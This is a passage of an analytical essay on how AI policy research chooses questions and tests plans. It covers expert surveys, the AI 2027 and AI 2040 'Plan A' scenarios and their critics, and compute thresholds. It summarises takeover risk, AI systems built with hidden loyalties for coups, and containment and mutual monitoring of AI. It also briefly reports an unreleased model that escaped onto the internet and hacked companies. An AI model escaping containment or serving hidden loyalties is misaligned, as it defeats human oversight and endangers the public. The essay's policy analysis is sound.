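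Apart from Kokotajlo's estimate, these numbers are invented, but they illustrate a distinction that people often miss. Short timelines are a strong argument against long research programmes but a much weaker one against a study of a few months, provided that it is really unclear whether the rule would do good or harm. If the rule were 90% likely to be good, acting now would be worth 8 and perfect knowledge only 9, so even a one-in-eight risk of losing the chance to act would be too high.

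### Which level to work on

If a field should do some research before acting, it still has to decide whether to study values, strategy or tactics. Rozendal and colleagues proposed that the total value produced at each level follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off.

Early research on strategy is slow for two reasons. People who don't yet know what they want often study strategic questions that turn out not to matter. The problems are also vague and tangled, so somebody has to separate them and define the terms before anyone can make much progress. After that, each good result leads to several new questions, and researchers can spot useless projects sooner. Eventually they have answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are very hard, depend on information nobody has yet, or are really about tactics. By then tactics research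 has gone through its own slow start, so an additional researcher does more good working on tactics.

Their rule of thumb is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". In 2019 they thought that level was strategy. The rule applies to the next person or dollar, not the whole field, since a moral philosopher may be more useful staying in moral philosophy. They could also use the model to answer the complaint that effective altruists talk a lot and do little, by saying that the field was still at an early stage and would act more as its plans became clearer.

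The model is plausible but almost impossible to test, because nobody can measure the value of strategy research well enough to draw the curve. A group that enjoys strategy can therefore always decide that the steep part still lies ahead. GovAI's Allan Dafoe instead advised newcomers to get a feel for the whole research landscape, because he thought people were too unsure what the core problems were to search for the single most important one.

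A reader named Max raised another objection in a comment under the article. He thought that strategy research done without data or practical detail had little left to offer on existential risk. FHI and others had put a lot of resources into such work, and he said that if more of it were still very valuable, he should be able to point to more specific results from the previous five years. He believed that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered but doubted that such research could find them.

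Max preferred what he called easy wins, such as better data on spending and progress in AI, a list of capability milestones for forecasters, and interviews with US officials about how they understood AI. He also doubted that uncertainty was a reason to avoid policymakers, because a researcher can learn how a government works without making recommendations.

Rozendal and colleagues conceded several points. They agreed that strategy research and tactics research should inform each other, that strategy without any data was useless, and that talking to officials carried little risk as long as nobody tried to change much. They still expected useful strategy research to need less data than Max thought. Max replied that they could prove him wrong by producing valuable results within a few years. The following year, MichaelA (2020) collected important strategic questions for Convergence Analysis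 in *Crucial questions for longtermists*, which was meant partly as a research agenda and partly as a reading list.

### Long reports on a single question

Open Philanthropy tried to get answers by paying for far more thorough research. Its staff used the term "worldview investigation" for a report that gives a numerical best guess on a fundamental question, such as when transformative AI will arrive or how hard it will be to align. Such a report often takes one to five years of full-time work. The group's reports on AI timelines came to about 355,000 words. It advised researchers to address the main question directly, give a figure even when much of the reasoning is shaky, and show rough drafts to others early.

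Those who favor such length argue that a short paper can seldom answer enough objections to persuade anyone or support later work. Saif Khan's papers on the computer chip supply chain were an example. One reader at Open Philanthropy couldn't tell from the first five whether they were making progress. By about the eighth, two years in, Khan had examined most of the premises and made a solid case for particular policies.

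A critic drew the opposite lesson, because Khan had published short pieces that others could attack along the way, as in ordinary research, where the overall picture emerges gradually. Open Philanthropy replied that this approach almost never succeeds in AI strategy when different people write the pieces, because a single team carries knowledge from one piece to the next that never gets into the papers.

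The critic's argument is now stronger on timing. On the assumptions used earlier, delaying a decision by three years to wait for a report would be worthwhile only if the report were almost certain to be right. An early draft with a rough number would help more than a finished book. But a government doesn't have to wait, and a long report can still guide later decisions.

### Asking the experts

Interviews are faster and can reveal opinions that nobody has written down. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what they expected to happen, what would prevent a catastrophe and what mistakes their field had made. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published the results.

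Eight of the 17 stressed technical solutions, seven stressed regulation, and six wanted to spread concern for safety among AI developers. Only three wanted to slow AI development. The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network. Six people chose it, although two spoke against it. Four chose testing models from the outside, and four chose governance. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract theory, a complaint close to Max's.

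Richard Ngo, one of the 17 interviewees, objected to worldview investigations. He preferred basic research, such as Epoch AI's data collection, and considered some of Open Philanthropy's reports too high-level to be robust. He thought that understanding a subject nearly always helps, often in ways nobody could have planned. Other participants objected to McLean's whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time thinking about how their work might have an effect.

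McLean was careful not to claim too much from such a small sample. He chose people partly for their seniority and partly because he could reach them, and all of them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old and influential group that many participants criticised. He did not cover every topic with every person, so the ten who didn't mention regulation did not necessarily oppose it. Four participants also complained that people in the field defer too much to a few leading thinkers and, if they were right, some of the 17 participants' opinions were not independent.

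The results are also dated. A minority of the experts McLean interviewed supported slowing AI down, but the AI company employees who signed the 2026 open letter asked for tools to do it. Either opinion has changed a lot since the interviews, or the interviews missed people who already held this view.

MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025) asked 48 experts to imagine unlimited money and talent, and to name the projects that would make them feel substantially better about the world's prospects within two years. The experts came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU's AI Office, several government AI safety institutes and elsewhere. Their answers produced 208 proposals in eight areas, from technical research to crisis preparation. MxSchons shared the report with the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving and other funders.

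Asking experts to imagine unlimited money encouraged ambitious ideas and gave funders 208 proposals to consider. But it gave the experts little reason to rank them, and a funder with a fixed budget needs to know which ten to support. Many of the experts also worked at AI companies, so they may have been reluctant to suggest that their employers should do less.

Surveys with fixed options make ideas easier to compare. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The three that did best were sharing reports of safety incidents, independent audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, experts considered 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. They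 had limited optimism about whether most were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical with each round. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

These results are compatible, because a measure can work well in theory and still be unlikely to pass. If a think tank read only the first survey, it would probably choose too many good ideas that could not become law. Reading only the second might lead it to give up on ideas that later became possible.

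Asking experts which dangers matter most doesn't always narrow the choices either. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A think tank with a dozen staff can't work on all 18, so it still has to ask where its own work would make a difference.

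### Inviting ideas from outside

An open call brings in people an interviewer would not have thought to approach. In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) invited scientists, engineers and others to write 16 proposals for projects that would prepare America for advanced AI. In January 2026, it opened the process to everyone. A pitch takes 200 to 400 words. Over 8 to 14 weeks, IFP and outside experts help turn the best pitches into outlines and then full plans of under 2,000 words. People whose plans are published receive $10,000, and those who supply only an idea can earn $1,000. IFP then tries to find funders and someone to lead each project.

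IFP uses a test similar to FHI's old one. A pitch must explain why the problem matters, how to build a specific solution and, to show neglect, why the market won't solve the problem fast enough. IFP especially wants pitches from people who would carry out their own ideas. That addresses a weakness of expert interviews, which can produce hundreds of good projects that nobody intends to start.

Early proposals in IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) included plans to rewrite vulnerable open-source software with AI and to protect American AI models from theft by the most capable governments. IFP was reacting partly to the AI safety community's earlier proposals, which it thought had been fairly criticised for relying on "brittle, top-down control", such as licences for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. It thought safety researchers had paid too little attention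 to defences for a world in which dangerous capabilities spread quickly.

That preference limits what the call can find, because people asked for things to build will rarely suggest that somebody stop doing something. In other IFP work, Fist and colleagues did recommend preparing the government to slow AI development if necessary. The 400-word format also puts dangers that need a long explanation at a disadvantage. A commenter on the article by Rozendal and colleagues had warned that donors tend to support arguments that are easy to follow, so the field prepares only for dangers that many people can grasp.

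### How Forethought chose its subjects

Forethought relies more on the judgement of its own researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse asked what would happen if AI systems took over most research and fitted a century of technological progress into a few years. They argued that governments would face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, including decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that depend on AI, claims to resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. Most work on existential risk from AI had focused on whether AI systems would pursue the right goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought the world could solve that problem and still handle these other decisions badly.

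A survey of many problems is too general to act on, so Forethought followed it with papers on single topics. The best known is *AI-Enabled Coups*, also from 2025, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Its central argument is that AI could remove a check on people who want to seize a country. They normally need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, any of whom can refuse, but AI could do the work instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways this could happen: leaders could replace people with AI systems personally loyal to them, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use, or a small group could have sole access to the most powerful AI.

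The risk of people using AI to seize power does well on FHI's test. A permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, and researchers had studied power grabs by AI systems much more than power grabs by people using them. Some experts already thought this was the wrong emphasis. Nora Belrose told McLean she put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and of extreme and permanent inequality at around 5%. The problem is also tractable, because the same precautions protect against many possible plotters, so nobody has to predict which one will try.

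The paper advises AI companies to forbid their models from helping with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, tighten security and give several independent groups access to their best capabilities. It advises governments to set rules for their own use of AI and to strengthen outside oversight of the leading projects. These measures would be less disruptive than a pause in AI development. But they require the people who could most easily misuse the technology to restrain themselves, so they have to be in place before anyone is tempted to misuse it.

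### Questions to leave for later AI systems

If AI systems will soon be better researchers than people, a think tank can save effort by leaving some questions to them. A question that would occupy a human team for three years might one day take AI systems an afternoon, so working on it now would waste scarce staff time. Bostrom uses an early form of this idea in one step of his reasoning about nanotechnology, where he prefers that superintelligence come first because it could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. The argument has become more practical as AI has taken on more research.

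MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some questions but argue that it fails for many others. Some dangers will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them, and some opportunities will close early. Rival countries may find it easier to agree on how to share power or resources while none of them knows who will be ahead.

The earlier calculation also applies to leaving a question to later AI, since that is a way of waiting. Here *d* is the chance that somebody makes the decision before the answer arrives. It may be small for the moral status of distant digital civilisations, but it is large for coups, since the dangerous period could begin before superintelligence exists. It is somewhere in between for what rights to give the first digital minds, because companies could create very large numbers of them before anyone has worked out a policy.

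Reliability matters just as much. In the table above, a study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, however fast it is. People may find it hard to tell whether an AI system's advice on strategy is any better than that, because they can't check a recommendation about the next century the way they can check a mathematical proof. Someone also has to ask the question and want an honest answer. A leader who has just seized power with the help of obedient AI systems probably wouldn't ask them how to restore democracy. Human researchers therefore have the strongest reason to work now on who will control advanced AI and how to tell whether its advice can be trusted, because the value of all its later answers depends on those two questions.

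## How written scenarios are used to test a plan

A think tank usually can't try out a recommendation in advance, because the situation it applies to lies in the future. It can instead write a story about that future and check whether the recommendation would work in it. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 blog post from the AI Futures Project, calls this scenario scrutiny and argues that many proposals fail it. If nobody can write a plausible, detailed story in which a government adopts a proposal and the world is better off, the proposal is probably flawed.

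In practice the method comes down to five steps:

1. Fix the starting conditions, such as the date, what AI can do, who is ahead and by how much.
2. Move the story forward, letting every company and government do what serves its own interests. The author keeps asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody has an obviously better move available.
3. Insert the proposal and ask what happens next, including how the people it restrains would try to escape it.
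4. Look for the first point where the story needs luck, or needs somebody to act against their interests for no stated reason.
5. Repair the proposal and start again, or drop it.

The post's fullest example is legal liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. It starts from the situation in *AI 2027*, the group's first scenario. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that speeds up its research 50-fold, but OpenBrain can't tell whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it gives up its lead if it stops. If Congress had passed a strict liability law in 2026, the law might have prevented some risky public releases, but it would barely affect this choice, because the prospect of a lawsuit is trivial compared with either danger.

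Supporters of liability have two replies, and the post accepts both. Those who mainly fear criminals misusing AI expect the courts to survive the disaster, so the threat of damages would still work. Others see liability as one part of a larger package. To test a partial measure like this, the post suggests finding a scenario in which it makes the difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far its writer had to depart from the expected course of events.

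Retraining programmes for displaced workers rest on an analogy with earlier machines, which created new jobs as they destroyed old ones. In a story where AI does all office work, people move into manual jobs or jobs where customers insist on a human. Whoever writes the story then has to work out how many such jobs exist, and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do the manual ones. A strategy of beating China to human-level AI is unfinished if it doesn't include a choice of what to do after that. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

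The AI Futures Project also caught a mistake of its own. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. The team realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its word, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and it changed its advice about what governments should do now. This is better evidence for the method than the other examples, in which writers refuted simplified versions of other people's ideas.

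A proposal can pass this test and still be bad. The post compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. A client should refuse a bid that has no blueprint, but shouldn't hire a builder just for submitting one.

### *AI 2027* and its record

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast. The authors wrote one period, asked what would follow from it, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays a company, a government or an AI system and pursues its goals. The exercises are useful because participants respond in ways the authors did not choose. The AI Futures Project offers to run the exercise for other groups.

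The story begins in 2025, when AI agents look impressive in demonstrations but bungle real tasks, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month. Coding agents then take over more of the work at the leading company. By March 2027 an AI is better than any human programmer, and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other the leading company goes back to a safer design just in time.

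The early part of *AI 2027* has held up well. In *Introducing Plan A*, published in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander credited the scenario with foreseeing the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Soon after the scenario came out, he had concluded from it that hacking would alarm governments before biological weapons did, and that governments would then face intense pressure to intervene. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 and the White House's response fit that pattern.

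Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the AI Futures Project's later work, found the political forecasts weaker. Its author thinks *AI 2027* was wrong to expect other people's beliefs about AI to converge on the group's. The review also puts the American lead over China at about eight months in 2026, much longer than DeepCent's two-month lag.

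*AI 2027* gives earlier dates than its authors now expect. In their next scenario, superintelligence arrives by default in 2030, and Kokotajlo now gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, more than a year later than in *AI 2027*. Their beliefs have changed less than these dates suggest, because *AI 2027* was set in the year Kokotajlo then thought most likely, and their median estimates were already later. Its most important forecasts concern the coming year, so nobody can grade them yet.

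### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2027* had millions of readers, including the US vice president, but it gave them no plan to follow. The AI Futures Project responded with *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026. The story assumes that the American government makes good choices. Everyone else acts as the authors think they really would, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit. So the plan is a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project treats the plan's effects as predictions.

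Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised. Governments should buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely among companies and countries, and keep the arrangement reversible. The United States and China would agree first, and eventually every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain would join. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would be able to check that it was doing so.

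| Period | What governments do | What happens to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal, declare their computing power and pause new training runs | Existing models go on serving customers |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes, and both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate | Models improve towards the level of the best human experts |
| Mid-2030s | They hold the ceiling there | Expert-level AI systems work on alignment and other problems |
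| 2040 | They hand some powers to AI systems they have good reason to trust | Superintelligence |

To verify compliance, the two countries would first take control of new chips. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so governments could restrict sales to licensed buyers and send inspectors. Customer records would help governments trace existing chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%. The owners would move these existing chips into licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment and foreign auditors would check what the chips were being used for. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial hardware cost of a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% on the price of each new data centre.

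Alexander thought the monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years. It was not ready by 1 December 2026, when David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, reviewed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026). He concluded that a treaty to pause training at that point would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

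The deal can last only so long, partly because some chips will stay hidden. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that nobody finds would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Alexander points out that treaties also end, citing the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let somebody train a dangerous AI on a university's equipment. For these reasons, the plan delays superintelligence by ten years and not fifty.

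The plan also needs a way to stop a country that breaks the deal, and the proposed method is called mutually assured compute destruction. America would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would stop working without regular coded messages from the rival. If one side cheated, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the buildings, which would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

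During the long hold in the later 2030s, safety would depend mainly on containment. The data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from different companies and countries would watch one another. Governments would give AI systems a final say over matters such as nuclear launches only after researchers had strong evidence that the systems were trustworthy, and people would still decide ordinary policy.

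Few readers would find life in this scenario slow, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as slowing everything down. The economy grows so fast that governments cap its growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend from AI profits.

The authors put the chance that something like the plan happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The day after publication, Larsen wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that the team still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. The team is also unsure about the pace, and Alexander says it would recommend going slower or faster in the 2030s if its calculations changed.

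### Plans for different levels of political will

*AI 2040* compares its plan with four others, and most of the labels follow a scheme that Ryan Greenblatt had published in 2025. Greenblatt sorted plans by how much political will they need, so that people could prepare for governments and companies less cooperative than they would like. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises the versions in *AI 2040*:

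- Plan A is the coordinated slowdown with China.
- Plan B is for the United States to sabotage rival projects and use the extra time for safety.
- Plan C is for the leading company to spend its lead on safety, which is roughly the course of *AI 2027*.
- Plan D is to race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks this is mostly the present course.
- Plan S is to shut down all development of more advanced AI.

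Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, but later raised the Plan A figure to 19%. These numbers are one informed person's degrees of belief, and nobody can check them against outcomes because no country has tried any of the plans. His estimate for Plan A nearly tripled, so the exact values don't deserve much weight.

The ranking is more robust. If the 45% risk under Plan D still holds, moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk by 38 percentage points on the first estimate and 26 on the second. A campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total risk by 0.38 or 0.26 percentage points. Either would be a very large benefit from a small change in the odds, so the revision would not change the advice to attempt such a campaign.

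The comparison probably overstates how much Plan A lowers the risk, though. A world whose governments can agree on such a deal is likely to have more careful leaders than one where companies race unchecked, and those leaders would lower the risk in other ways too. Some of the 26 or 38 points would therefore come from the leaders, not the plan. The estimates are also of little use for judging what happens if countries start Plan A and it then collapses.

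### Where critics think the plan breaks

Tom Davidson thinks that if the Plan A deal collapsed, the result could be worse than if no one had tried it. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to holding back a fire while filling the city with wood, because the deal restrains AI software but the world keeps building chips. In the figures he takes from the AI Futures Project, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes a runaway cycle of AI improving AI about five times faster. The cycle would therefore run about 25 (5²) times faster after a collapse in 2033, and about 600 (5⁴) times faster after one in 2040. A process that would once have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033, or a day in 2040.

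The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that it would. Detecting a violation might take days, and the cheat could have won by then. He worries most that the other side wouldn't carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds its fire because the other would retaliate. China would leave America's data centres standing for the same reason, since America would destroy China's in return. China would also fall further behind. In the scenario it has roughly half as much computing power as America by 2040, but if both sides had to fall back on the chips they had in storage, it would have only a tenth as much. Robots could also quickly rebuild what was lost, so each country would have to be ready to destroy most of the other's modern industry.

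Whether Plan A is safer than Plan D depends on how likely the deal is to last. Suppose, for illustration, that a collapse would leave a 70% risk of takeover, and that Greenblatt's estimates for Plan A apply to a deal that holds. Starting Plan A would then be less risky than Plan D, which has a 45% risk of takeover, only if the deal had at least a 49% chance of holding, using his later estimate, or 40% using his first. Davidson points out that people who already think catastrophe is almost certain have much less to lose by trying.

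Davidson leans towards freezing the supply of chips first and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could still build more data centres, whereas hardly anyone would agree to demolish existing ones. He concedes that this could produce AI whose reasoning is harder to read, and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. He remains sympathetic to Plan A overall, and had told the AI Futures Project about the problem when he read a draft.

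*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a gap much earlier in the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China gives in. The reviewer doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy without first agreeing on how to settle such disputes. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation.

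The reviewer also questions whether China would feel far enough behind to want a deal. The team accepted that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up, though America might then be keener. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that inspectors can find out whether a country has broken an agreement, but can't give it a reason to stay once its leaders or its relative power have changed. These are serious findings by the standards of scenario scrutiny, because they concern whether each government would sign a deal and stay in it.

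Other critics want a stronger plan. Nate Soares of MIRI praised *AI 2040* as the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but he expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. He hopes that attempting Plan A would produce enough warning signs to persuade leaders to switch to a shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also from MIRI, describes a stricter treaty. A coalition led by America and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people would keep access to current AI. According to *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)*, the AI Futures Project objects to a permanent halt because it would almost certainly collapse and would give secret projects more time.

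Maxwell Tabarrok, whose criticism Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the plan gives up too much for a vague benefit. He asks what anybody could have learned about making Mythos safe if AI development had paused in 2023. He expects safety to keep improving along with capability because customers want AI they can control. Larsen replied that Plan A would scale up quickly to AI as capable as top experts and pause only then. That answers part of the objection, since researchers would have far better tools during the pause than they had in 2023. But it doesn't address the doubts of people who reject the danger, such as the journalist Timothy Lee, who found the whole scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start.

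Ramez Naam, another critic in Mowshowitz's collection, believes the authors have good intentions but calls the controls on computing a recipe for authoritarianism. Alexander answered this kind of charge in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the rules for chips to American rules for drugs such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections. The comparison works for factories and large buyers but less well for privacy, because the monitoring would give governments physical access to most of what people ask AI to do. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* found little in the plan to enforce its promises of confidentiality. The team replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that Plan A could still work with much more private use.

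### Why a detailed story can mislead

Detail makes a story easier to imagine, and people tend to judge easily imagined events as more likely, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. But every added event can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true. If a plan needs ten things to happen, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the plan has a 35% chance of working. With twenty such steps, the chance falls to 12%. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote that his first reaction to *AI 2040* was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem is, and that the plan was still the best available.

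The calculation is too harsh if a plan can still work when some steps fail. Greenblatt argues that Plan A can, because verification and openness would help a good deal even if governments did the rest badly. A fair test would therefore identify the steps the plan can't do without. Readers of a story have trouble identifying these steps, as *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges, because a narrative presents guesses and near-certainties with equal confidence.

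A scenario's authors also decide how everyone in it responds. One reader of that post objected that the search for equilibrium assumes rational governments, and that a personal insult to President Trump could shift American policy even if the country's interests had not changed. Tabletop exercises reduce the problem, but players who share the authors' outlook may make the same mistakes. Richard Ngo, who helped improve *AI 2040* before publication, complained of "selective optimism". He found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates the two, though many people will read only the story.

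The assumption that helps the plan most is that the American government is wise. The authors acknowledge this openly, but the story therefore can't test the step many critics consider hardest. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the story also assumes that by 2028 politicians will see AI as a race to superintelligence, inseparable from rivalry with China. The commenter thought it at least as likely that a government would take over the AI companies, a simple and popular move that the story leaves out.

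### Several futures at once

Governments more often write several scenarios and look for measures that work in all of them. According to Brookings (2020), planners who use only one scenario are more likely to anchor, which means judging everything by a first estimate. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by the British government's science office, GO-Science, starts from six factors that are both important and very uncertain. GO-Science combined these in different ways to create five contrasting futures, and it expects the real future to contain elements of each. It left out any response by the British government so that officials can add a policy to each future and compare the results.

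*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also has five scenarios, ranging from a new slump in AI to an explosive acceleration. CFG took comments from an independent group of experts and spoke to the *AI 2027* team. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop in Washington in July 2026 that used only two scenarios. The 46 participants came from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies. They worked backwards from both scenarios to find steps worth taking that year whichever one came true.

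This approach guards against relying on a single forecast, but it favours modest measures. Research into verification passes easily, as it passed the Institute for Progress's low-regret tests. Plan A fails because it would impose heavy burdens for no benefit if AI stalls. Mowshowitz, who is broadly sympathetic to the plan, agrees that it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Yet rejecting every measure that has a bad outcome in one future also rules out the only measures strong enough for the most dangerous future, so somebody still has to judge how likely each future is.

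Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to postpone that judgement. He can't tell whether AI will remain a normal technology or become superintelligent by 2030. He suggests that sceptics and worriers agree now on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Both groups could accept this, since sceptics expect the triggers never to happen and worriers expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since the field has already carried on without slowing down after several events that people once called obvious warning signs.

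Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, has asked supporters of other strategies to write theirs out as full scenarios, because he thinks none of them has been publicly tested in nearly as much depth as Plan A. Full scenarios would let critics compare the plans' weak points directly. Critics currently raise more specific objections to Plan A than to the other plans, partly because Plan A is more detailed.

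## How a strategic aim becomes a recommendation that can be carried out

A plan that holds up as a story can still be useless to an official, who needs to know which office should act, under which law and with whose money. A recommendation that somebody can carry out has to specify six things, and well-known proposals have left out each of them:

- A named body with legal authority. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable AI models and enforce them, perhaps through licences. They left open which agency should do this in each country and whether it would need new powers.
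- An instrument, meaning the law, rule, contract or grant that makes something happen. The AI company employees who wrote the open letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing. IFP, which wrote its 23 recommendations in response, objected that this could mean many different policies.
- A measurable trigger. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for voluntary government testing of "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before their release. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, agencies were to decide later, through a classified process, which models that meant.
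- A budget and staff. Lawfare discussed another proposed order, with a 90-day window for testing, and called it an open question whether the federal testing centre had the resources.
- A way to check compliance. In September 2026 Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) noted in November that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, which may partly close the gap.
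- A route to adoption. *AI 2040* simply assumes a wise American government, and Semafor objected that brave global leadership is scarcer than computer chips.

Some of these omissions were deliberate. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to start a discussion, and they said their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation. A very specific request can also be premature if it commits people to the wrong agency or the wrong number. But somebody has to supply the missing details before the policy can be carried out, and that person will decide much of what it does.

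### The training-compute threshold, from paper to law

Several governments now place extra requirements on AI developers once they use a certain amount of computing power to train a model. A model's training compute is usually measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train it, each of which is a single calculation such as one multiplication. The most common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOPs, or a hundred trillion trillion.

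*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, had 24 authors, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GovAI and Convergence Analysis. It proposed regulating general-purpose models that might turn out to be dangerous, but nobody had a reliable way to tell in advance which ones would. An appendix therefore discussed several ways to define the models to be regulated. One was to include any general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the paper gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example, not a recommendation.

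They liked the simplicity of this approach. A developer would know before training whether the rules applied, and a company that could afford so much computing could probably afford to comply. But they also foresaw that better algorithms would let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, and that somebody could download a free model that fell below the threshold and train it further.

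At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed executive order 14110, which used the same number. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to require companies to report their training plans, security and safety test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days at its theoretical top speed.

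The order named an agency, an instrument and a trigger, but RAND researchers warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. The government proposed a lasting reporting rule that September but, as IFP notes, never finished it. Trump revoked the order early in his second term, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

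The European Union set a threshold ten times lower and put it in a law, which is harder to undo. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

US states kept using the order's figure of 10²⁶ after the order ended. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used it, but the state adopted the same figure a year later in a milder law, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act uses it too. Both laws apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. IFP points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its unreleased models had got onto the internet and hacked other companies.

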